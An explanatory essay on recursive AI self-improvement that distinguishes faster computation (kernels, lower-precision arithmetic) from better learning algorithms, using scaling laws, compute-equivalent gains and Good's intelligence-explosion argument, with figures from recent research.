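# Faster computation and better learning algorithms in recursive AI improvement

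## What is being improved when AI improves AI?

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to produce better AI systems, which can then help to produce still better ones. Some of this help is already routine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026.

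"Better AI" can mean quite different things. An AI system may find a faster way to run an existing computation, or it may find a change in how a model learns. Knowing how developers make a model and what they pay for helps explain why the difference matters.

### How a model learns

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions containing an enormous number of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The input passes through layers of simple units, and the weights set how strongly each unit acts on the units in the next layer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a network that tells dogs from cats. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, which the network has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. A computer searches for weights that make the function fit a collection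 of labelled pictures, much as one would fit a line through points on a graph, so nobody writes the rule by hand.

A language model works the same way with text. It takes a passage cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The search for good weights is called the training run.

To train a network, developers first collect text, filter it and remove duplicates. They hold some of it back because a network can memorise its training text, and only by testing it on unfamiliar text can they tell whether it has learned patterns that apply beyond that training text. Then they choose an architecture, which is the layout of the layers and the operations that connect them. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which can focus on the parts of the input that matter most for each prediction. The network's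 weights start as random numbers, so its first predictions are useless.

The loss measures how poor a model's predictions are, so lower is better. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. If it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

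Next comes the update rule. Calculus yields, for each weight, the gradient: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The simplest rule, gradient descent, moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. After the update, the computer takes another batch of text, measures the loss and adjusts the weights again, repeating this until the data or the budget runs out. For a leading model, this first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Each chip does part of the work and exchanges results with the others. Afterwards, developers usually train the model further,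 on narrower sets of examples or with rewards for good answers. This later training uses different data and a different loss, but it repeats the same loop of measuring the loss and adjusting the weights.

The learning algorithm consists of the objective (what the loss measures), the update rule, the architecture and the training procedure. Together they determine what a model learns from a given amount of data and computing power.

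### Running the model, and the chips underneath

Using a finished model is called inference, and the model's weights no longer change at this stage. A user's question passes through the layers, and the model produces one token. The computer appends that token to the text and runs the extended text through the model again to get the next one. So-called reasoning systems produce a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, so their inference takes much more computation.

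Training and inference both use compute, which here means the number of arithmetic operations rather than the chips, and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) approximates training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the experts' assessment. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, so developers use many chips at once.

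Two programs can do the same arithmetic on the same chip, and one may finish in half the time. Much of the difference comes from kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The parts of the chip that do arithmetic often stand idle while numbers travel to them from memory. The kernel determines which numbers travel when and how the chip splits up the work, so a better kernel produces the same result sooner.

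### What more compute buys

Training a model with more compute makes it better, and to a surprising degree researchers can forecast by how much. The loss on held-out text falls along a smooth curve as the model and its dataset grow. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A widely used one, the Chinchilla law of 2022, has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, and researchers estimate the constants from many small, cheap runs. Lovelace and colleagues explain E as a floor that no model gets below, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. They explain A/N^α as the penalty for a model too small to represent all the patterns in the language, and B/D^β as the penalty for too little data. Both penalties shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but slowly, because the exponents α and β are small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)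 notes that, for scaling laws in general, a small exponent means that multiplying the compute many times over may reduce the loss only modestly. Hanada reports that doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, and that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters.

Returns diminish steeply, but predictably enough for developers to plan around. This pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is an observed regularity, however, and could break down beyond the tested range. Lower loss also does not necessarily make a model more useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

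A scaling law is also specific to a particular learning algorithm. Buying more chips, or using existing chips more efficiently, moves a developer further along the same curve, but changing the algorithm may produce a different curve.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described how machines might improve machines as early as 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which now looks like a good guess. He declined to guess what principles later ones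 would use, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

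Good's argument establishes a sequence in which every machine is better than its designer. This makes a feedback loop plausible, but it doesn't show that the loop would be strong enough to cause an explosion, because the improvements could get smaller. If the first successor is 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the sequence never ends, but the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. Each improvement could also take longer than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main objection to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since ideas may become harder to find or the feedback may run into a bottleneck.

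Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process long before that. The designers become faster but no more intelligent. Chalmers holds that either explosion could happen without the other, and he does not count a pure gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. A faster inference kernel is a pure gain in speed, because the same model gives the same answers sooner.

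*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes Good's idea as a feedback process in the development of technology that can run through a whole research organisation, including its people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. The process is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. It does not require a program that rewrites its own code, although people often picture it that way.

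### Competing definitions

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, and people now use it to mean rather different things. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tried to clarify the term in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. They found that people agree only that it involves feedback, with models' capabilities contributing to the improvement of models.

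Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any such feedback. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, say every year, and growth is faster than exponential when those intervals get shorter. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and they write that AI cannot yet do this.

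Autonomy and acceleration can occur separately. A laboratory run entirely by AI systems might still slow down if each discovery were much harder than the last, and progress might speed up for years while people still chose the research directions. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of usage since Good, quotes Clark's newsletter, also from June 2026, which distinguishes a "maximalist" version, the autonomous one, from a "prosaic" version in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speedup compounds.

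Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. On the loosest definition, which requires only some feedback, it has, because Claude writes a share of Anthropic's code. On Favaro and Clark's definition, it has not. If the test is acceleration, the answer depends on measurements that are still crude. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback was too weak to cause acceleration, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

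The loose definition covers almost everything, including the decades-old practice of using computers to design computers. Some authors therefore require more than repeated improvement. Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical work, that a system can repeatedly optimise something without getting better at optimising. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns this into a criterion: each system in a sequence must help build a successor that can make further improvements with fewer resources, or larger ones with the same resources.

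Cunningham and his co-authors gave up on "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Here, "self-sustaining acceleration" refers to that strong case, and "recursive self-improvement" refers to any feedback in which an AI system's abilities help to produce a better successor, whether the feedback is weak or strong and whether or not people take part. The broader term is useful for sorting individual discoveries because it does not prejudge how much any of them matters.

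### A faster kernel and a better loss function

If an AI agent rewrites a kernel to run 20 per cent faster, and that kernel took up half the time of a training run, the run finishes about 8 per cent sooner. The finished model has the same abilities and, apart from rounding differences, the same weights. The developer can use the freed chip time for a longer run or more experiments.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup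 of real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair.

Now suppose that another agent invents a loss function from which a model learns more, given the same text. The chips do as much arithmetic as before and take as long over it. This time the weights come out different, and the model is better at predicting text it has not met. (The developer would have to check this on a common test, because losses from two different loss functions are not comparable.)

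Real changes to training can have this kind of effect. When developers run short of good text, they train on the same text several times, and the model begins to memorise it. Lovelace and colleagues measured the damage by training hundreds of small models, with up to one billion parameters and up to 16 passes over the data. One remedy they tested was weight decay, which adjusts the update rule to pull every weight slightly towards zero at each step. At ten times the standard strength, it reduced their measure of the damage by about 70 per cent. People ran these experiments, and they changed the update rule rather than the loss function, but the models learned more from the text they had.

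A faster kernel and a better loss function could look similar in a budget, since each lets a developer reach a given model quality for less money. Their effects on the next round of research are harder to equate. The kernel lets the same AI researcher do more work in a given time, while the loss function may produce a more capable researcher. The question is whether AI can keep improving itself through the extra work alone.

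## How do the kinds of improvement differ?

A faster kernel is a throughput gain because it does the same computation in less time. A better loss function is a compute-efficiency gain because it lets a model learn the same things with less computation. A capability-ceiling gain gives a model an ability that the old method would not reach with any practical amount of compute, and it need not save time or computation.

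### A test for each kind

A change is a throughput gain if the old and new programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, apart from rounding, and the new one is faster or cheaper to run. One example is FlashAttention, a kernel for attention, the operation with which a transformer picks out the relevant parts of its input. It gives the same result as ordinary attention code but processes the numbers in small blocks, so fewer of them have to move to and from memory. Byrnes (2026) writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it apparently made some training setups three times as fast and sped up others by less.

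An algorithm that multiplies two matrices with fewer multiplications also counts as faster computation, because the product is the same. It can be mistaken for a better learning algorithm because it lowers the FLOP count, which is why outputs are worth comparing first.

A compute-efficiency gain shifts the curve of performance against training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) expresses this shift as a function f(C). If the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if a new update rule needs 5 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a loss that used to take 10^21, the gain is 2.

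The gain from a better algorithm can change with scale. Gundlach and his co-authors compared small transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A figure measured on small models may therefore be badly wrong for large ones.

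A faster kernel leaves this curve where it was, but would move it if the horizontal axis showed hours or dollars instead of operations.

A capability-ceiling gain is clearest when the old method's performance levels off below the new system's. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain may then be undefined because, informally, the old method would need infinite compute to match the new system. For example, a model that accepts only text can't answer a question about a photograph, however much text it trains on.

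Training can also stop benefiting from more compute because it becomes unstable. If gradients explode in every run above a certain size, adding compute beyond that size doesn't help. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that much research on models has gone into removing obstacles like this, and that its main value was making more compute usable. Experiments on small models would not measure most of that value, because the obstacles only appear in large runs.

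### Two meanings of "efficiency"

The literature uses "efficiency" for both throughput gains and compute-efficiency gains. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, defines software progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability, and calls the saving a "compute efficiency gain". *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) describes lower-precision arithmetic as a way to improve "training efficiency", meaning that the chips do the same work faster.

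Some people deliberately count the two together. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that a "compute multiplier" could be a better architecture or a better way of running the model on the hardware. He guessed that such improvements were worth about a factor of 4 a year. Byrnes counts only improvements to the learning algorithm, and excludes the transformer and its correct tuning. He guesses that what remains has produced less than a factor of 10 in total since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, though he says he has never trained a language model. They may well disagree about the facts, but much of the gap between their estimates could come from what they count.

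Byrnes also suspects some double-counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate. It buys more chips, the extra traffic between them lowers utilization to 40 per cent, and its engineers bring it back to 60, making the new cluster 1.5 times as productive. Someone who measures the company's compute by counting its chips and assuming the usual utilization has already included that factor, so adding a 1.5-fold "algorithmic" gain would count it twice.

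### Systems, data and algorithm design

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, divide the field differently, by the part of AI development that an agent works on. Their benchmark gives AI agents the code of ten research projects and asks them to improve the training algorithm. They distinguish three levels:

- Systems engineering covers kernels, the division of work among chips, and communication between chips. Its limit is the hardware, since a kernel that already runs as fast as the chip allows can't get any faster.
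- Data work covers the choice, filtering and generation of training examples. Its limits are a finite stock of human text, generated text that largely repeats what models already know, and steeply diminishing returns to more tokens.
- Algorithm design covers objectives, update rules, regularization (methods that discourage memorising, such as weight decay) and schedules. Chi and colleagues set no limit on it.

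They treat algorithm design as special because a better objective or update rule produces more capability from the same compute, and the gain carries over to every later training run. They argue that if self-improvement is to compound, most of the compounding has to come from algorithm design.

The next training run inherits a faster kernel as well as a better update rule, so inheritance alone doesn't separate the levels. They differ more in how long the benefit lasts and how far it can grow. Byrnes points out that engineers tune kernels to particular chips and model sizes, and have to redo much of the work when either changes. A good update rule can remain useful through several generations of chips, which gives algorithm design an advantage but doesn't show that good update rules are plentiful.

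Chi and colleagues also needed a rule for telling an algorithmic change from tuning. Tuning adjusts hyperparameters, which are numbers the training algorithm takes as given, such as the learning rate. An algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm itself. In gradient descent, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 is tuning, but using only the sign of the gradient is an algorithmic change. The distinction doesn't depend on how much code changes, since a one-line edit can replace the learning rule and a thousand-line rewrite can leave it unchanged.

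Their rule is sensible, but its boundaries are unclear in some cases. They count schedules as algorithm design, although a schedule is only a plan for changing the learning rate during training. When they classify what agents did, they group data with the loss and the update rule under "how the model learns", but their list of levels keeps data separate. Neither choice is wrong. The scheme sorts improvements by what someone edited, while the three tests sort them by their effects, and one edit can have more than one kind of effect.

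### Does the limit on data hold?

The low ceiling on data work seems to conflict with evidence that data has driven much of the recent progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

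These gains are compatible with a finite stock of data, because most of them came from picking better pages out of the same public archive of the web. Patel and Han describe this as using up a resource that can't be replenished. They also doubt that the result carries over to the largest models. Training a small model on bad text wastes its limited capacity, but a large model can absorb almost any text. A developer who filters hard for a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger, messier collection.

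Millidge (2025) makes a broader claim in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, performs vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup, and he attributes almost all of the difference to data. He argues from experience, without detailed measurements. The gain may also look larger on benchmarks than it is, because he thinks the newer data closely targets the skills they test.

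The proposed limit is weakest where it concerns generated data. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unchecked output gets worse, but developers can often check the output. In one task, Chi and colleagues have agents train a model to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The agents whose models reached a perfect score generated many puzzles and labelled every step with the best move. The supply of human text doesn't limit that kind of data. Much of the data that companies now buy also consists of tasks in simulated websites and software, where a model can produce new attempts for as long as the developer pays for them.

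So the limit seems to hold for filtering existing human text, but it is unproven for data that a program can check. The important unknown is how much a model learns about everything else from checkable tasks. Whether or not the limit holds, better data can pass the test for a compute-efficiency gain, because it moves the curve even when the learning algorithm stays the same.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

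A chip can multiply numbers faster if it stores each one in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 different values, and 4 bits can represent only 16. According to *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025), going from 8 bits to 4 on one of Nvidia's recent chips can almost double the rate of arithmetic and roughly halve the energy used.

This looks like a throughput gain, but strictly speaking it fails the output test. The chip rounds every number more coarsely, the errors feed into the updates, and training ends with different weights and usually a slightly higher loss. Castro and colleagues deal with this by adding two factors to a scaling law much like the Chinchilla law:

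L = (A/(N × eff_N)^α + B/(D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

Both factors, eff_N and eff_D, are 1 at full precision and smaller at lower precision. Rounding while the model makes predictions acts like a loss of parameters (eff_N), and rounding while computing the gradients acts like a loss of data (eff_D).

Suppose, for illustration, that 4-bit gradients lower eff_D to 0.8 and nothing else changes. Training on 100 billion tokens then teaches the model only as much as 80 billion would have. The developer can make up for this by training on 125 billion, which takes 25 per cent more FLOP. But if the arithmetic runs twice as fast, the longer run still finishes in less than two-thirds of the original time.

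Recent experiments suggest that training with lower-precision arithmetic can reduce a model's quality only slightly. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit arithmetic, whose loss closely tracked that of an 8-bit version. Agrusa and colleagues trained two models on a trillion tokens each. With their best recipe, the final loss was within 1.2 per cent of that from 16-bit training for one model and 0.81 per cent for the other.

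Training in the chip's faster 4-bit mode also required changes to the training method. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15 per cent of the layers in 16 bits. When they put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, its training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also mixed the numbers together at random before rounding, which stops a few extreme values from distorting the rest, and corrected the gradients so that rounding errors don't all push in the same direction. Short tests didn't reliably show which recipe was best, because the weaker ones often looked better at first and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

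Four-bit training is best described as a throughput gain with a small loss of compute efficiency. The gradient corrections are themselves compute-efficiency gains, because they recover some of the efficiency lost to rounding.

### Tuned learning rates and larger batches

Under the rule in *AI4AI-Bench*, tuning the learning rate changes an input and does not count as discovering a new algorithm. But if the old value was poor, the model now reaches the same loss with fewer operations, so the change is a compute-efficiency gain when judged by its effect.

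Such gains can be substantial. In 2022, researchers realised that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, changes only the balance between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, while most of the individual changes to the transformer that they tested gave less than a twofold gain. But once developers have found the best value of a setting for a given algorithm and scale, they can gain nothing more by adjusting it.

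Tuning can also make one algorithm look better than another. Gundlach and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent needed about 1.7 times as much compute as Adam, a popular update rule that adapts the step size for each weight. They add that other researchers have found a much smaller gap with the right settings. Before crediting an AI agent with a better update rule, one would want to know how thoroughly it tuned the old one.

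When a speedup permits a larger batch, the speedup and the larger batch are separate changes. Suppose a new kernel uses less memory, and the developer uses the freed memory to double the batch, so that the computer processes twice as many examples before each update. The larger batch changes the final weights. With the batch held fixed, the new kernel gives the same weights as the old one, so the kernel is a throughput gain. The larger batch is a hyperparameter change that the developer could have made with the old kernel, though more slowly, by adding up the gradients from two small batches before each update.

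A larger batch may not help. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with ordinary gradient descent when the batch size exceeded 128.

### What counts as affordable

The test for a capability-ceiling gain depends on a computing budget, and these budgets have grown enormously. OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10^19 operations to train in 2018, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 in 2026, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI Loops 101*. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single data center could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month.

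The switch from LSTMs to transformers shows how this affects the test. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gap at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP to match a transformer trained with that amount. In 2018, that was about 250,000 times the compute used to train GPT-1, and no developer would have considered it. In 2026, it is about a two-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. An LSTM could therefore now reach an ability that was beyond any affordable LSTM in 2018, though a transformer would need far less compute.

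These figures are rough. The LSTMs in the experiments had at most 20.5 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The researchers estimated a 3,360-fold total gain from all the improvements they studied, but this ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they varied the difference between the two architectures' scaling exponents by 25 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, compute budgets grow 352-fold in a little over three and a half years. One can therefore think of many capability-ceiling gains as a head start, because the new method gives developers an ability some years before growing budgets would have let them achieve it with the old method. The head start is longer for a university group with a small budget, and it would last indefinitely if budgets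 stopped growing. If the old method's curve flattens out before reaching the ability, no budget is large enough, however long developers wait.

### Familiar techniques, sorted

Several well-known techniques fall under more than one kind, or change kind with the budget.

| Technique | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Throughput | It gives the same result with less traffic to and from memory. |
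| 4-bit training | Throughput, with a small compute-efficiency loss | The arithmetic runs up to twice as fast as in 8 bits, but rounding raises the loss slightly. |
| Mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of the model | Compute-efficiency | Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reaches the same performance with as little as half the compute. |
| Chinchilla scaling | Compute-efficiency | A better balance of parameters and data moves the curve, although the learning rule stays the same. |
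| Filtering the training text | Compute-efficiency | Models reach the same test scores with less compute, at least when they are small. |
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | Compute-efficiency; capability-ceiling on a limited budget | The saving grows with scale until the LSTM becomes unaffordable. |
| Accepting images as well as text | Capability-ceiling | More training on text alone never lets a model see a photograph. |
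| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards correct answers after long working | Compute-efficiency or capability-ceiling | One estimate equates it with about 10 times more pre-training compute, but Byrnes lists it among changes that "efficiency" doesn't really capture. |

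## Does counting everything as compute erase the difference?

Researchers often measure faster kernels, better update rules and extra chips on one scale, training compute. On that scale, the difference between faster computation and better learning seems to disappear.

### A common unit

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements tested on different benchmarks. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a knowledge quiz may be very different amounts of progress, so they converted improvements into training compute. If an improved model trained with compute C performs as well as an unimproved one trained with compute C′, the gain is C′/C.

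Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by this gain, or the amount the old method would have needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had already used the idea to compare the largest training runs of 2012 and 2018. The compute used in these runs had grown 300,000-fold, and they estimated that better algorithms had made each operation 25 times as effective, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this figure more speculative than their other results.

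A faster kernel has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1, because the model needs as many operations as before. It still raises effective compute, because the chips get through more operations in the same time:

effective compute = gain × chips × running time × peak rate per chip × utilization

Doubling any factor on the right doubles the total. Kernels that run the whole training program twice as fast double the utilization, a learning rule that needs half the operations doubles the gain, and buying twice as many chips has the same effect on the total as either.

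Suppose the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor that no model can get below, is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is effective compute. Since 2^−0.15 is about 0.90, doubling any one of the three factors cuts the reducible loss by about 10 per cent, and nobody could tell from the finished model's loss which one the developer had doubled. Doubling all three gives eight times the effective compute and cuts the reducible loss by about 27 per cent.

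Like Amodei, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) merge the two kinds of improvement. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* examines whether AI could keep improving if governments restricted access to chips. It lists FlashAttention, which changes only the speed, alongside changes in architecture that help a model learn. It also calculates some gains from measured speedups. For one form of sparse attention, in which each token uses only some of the earlier ones, it converts a ninefold speedup in making predictions and a sixfold speedup in computing gradients into a compute-equivalent gain of about 7. Merging the two kinds is reasonable for the paper's question, because a developer with few chips benefits from either, but we can't tell from the figure how much of the benefit came from better learning.

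### A method that gets better with scale

The three doublings are interchangeable because each multiplies effective compute by a fixed factor. With both axes logarithmic, the reducible loss falls along a straight line, and a fixed factor shifts that line sideways without changing its slope.

Now suppose that a new architecture raises the exponent from 0.15 to 0.18, so that the line is steeper. Somewhere the old and new lines cross. If compute and reducible loss both equal 1 at the crossing, the two methods follow

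old method: reducible loss = C^−0.15

new method: reducible loss = C^−0.18

To match an old model trained with compute C, the new method needs C^(0.15/0.18), or C^(5/6). Dividing C by this amount gives the compute-equivalent gain function:

f(C) = C / C^(5/6) = C^(1/6)

| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 3.2 |
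| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 |

No single multiplier describes this method. Below the crossing, it is worse than the old method, so a team that tested it only on small models would probably discard it. Sanderson and colleagues saw something like this when they trained small language models of two sizes. The techniques they expected to help at scale made the smaller models worse and made little net difference to the larger ones.

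*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) points out that computer scientists know the same pattern from ordinary algorithms. Suppose one program takes 1,000 × N steps to process N items and another takes N² steps. The second program is ten times as fast with 100 items but a thousand times slower with a million, so which program is faster depends on the number of items.

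When the slopes differ, the gain also depends on which method's compute goes into the formula. Gundlach and colleagues define their function in terms of the old method's compute, which gives C^(1/6). Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's compute, and the same two lines give C^(1/5), or 4.0 at a thousand and 15.8 at a million. Both definitions are correct, and they agree whenever the gain is constant.

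A better exponent, which makes the line steeper, also increases the gain from every later kernel and chip. With the new method, doubling the real compute cuts the reducible loss by almost 12 per cent instead of 10. In the old method's units, it multiplies effective compute by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. A new kernel doesn't increase the gain from later improvements in this way, because it doesn't change the exponent.

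Exponents seem to differ between real architectures. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. By the same algebra, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. But when they removed four later refinements of the transformer together, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Those refinements therefore have much the same effect as adding chips, at least in models as small as the ones they trained.

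Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at small compute budgets but was worse than no filtering at large ones.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a company trains the same recipe, a transformer with mixture of experts, with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the recipe's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM still grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the advantage widens with scale. Its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2.

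The two growth rates measure different things. The 63 per cent rate is how quickly a rival still using LSTMs would fall behind. It is not evidence that anyone at the company discovered anything that year. A reader who mistook it for the rate of invention would wrongly expect progress to continue if the company stopped buying chips.

The zero depends on the assumption by Gundlach and his co-authors that the gain from mixture of experts is a constant factor of 2, which may be wrong. Forethought points to two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. If those studies are right, the gain over an ordinary transformer would also grow, though the recipe still wouldn't have changed.

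The choice of accuracy target matters as much as the choice of rival. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or hard. An old model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the newer algorithms look only slightly better. If the target is hard, the old model may need an enormous amount of compute, and nearly all of the improvement is then attributed to the newer algorithms.

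Multiplying gains is also risky. Gains from chips and utilization multiply by definition, but changes to a learning algorithm often interact. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured for individual changes, the result was a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over their LSTM. The finished transformer's measured advantage, at the same loss target, was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, and one would then give the modern engine too much credit.

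### When the old method can't get there

A gain can also grow without limit. Suppose, for illustration, that both methods improve as C^−0.15, but the old one gets stuck at a reducible loss of 0.1:

old method: reducible loss = 0.1 + C^−0.15

new method: reducible loss = C^−0.15

When the new method uses 1,000 units of compute, the old one needs about 9 times as much to match it. At a million units, the old one needs about 38,000 times as much. Once the new method passes about 4.6 million, its loss falls below 0.1, and the old method can't match it with any amount of compute. Effective compute is then undefined, although the new method's loss keeps falling as smoothly as before.

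Hernandez and Brown argue that new abilities probably account for more of AI's progress than observable savings in compute do. Their method measures savings only from the point when a system first reaches some level of performance, so it leaves out whatever made that level possible. They guess that DQN, an earlier game-learning method, could easily have needed a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. For brute-force search, the ratio would be astronomical. They recommend looking at the whole graph of performance against compute in such cases, because a huge ratio may not mean much by itself.

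Some changes are hard to place on the graph. Byrnes lists several that "efficiency" doesn't really capture, including long reasoning, training on human feedback, handling images or sound as well as text, and using tools.

Human-feedback training shows the difficulty. After pre-training, a model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question is another question. To make it more helpful, developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use the predictions as a reward for the first. This changes what the model uses its knowledge for. Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate the compute-equivalent gain for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained in this way. The extra training took about 0.3 per cent of the original compute. The gain was more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on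 some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many others. Because the gains vary so much by task, their average would be useless to anyone deciding what to build.

Tools raise the same problem in a milder form. Toolformer, a fairly small language model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. But 20 times more pre-training would also have improved abilities that a calculator doesn't help with.

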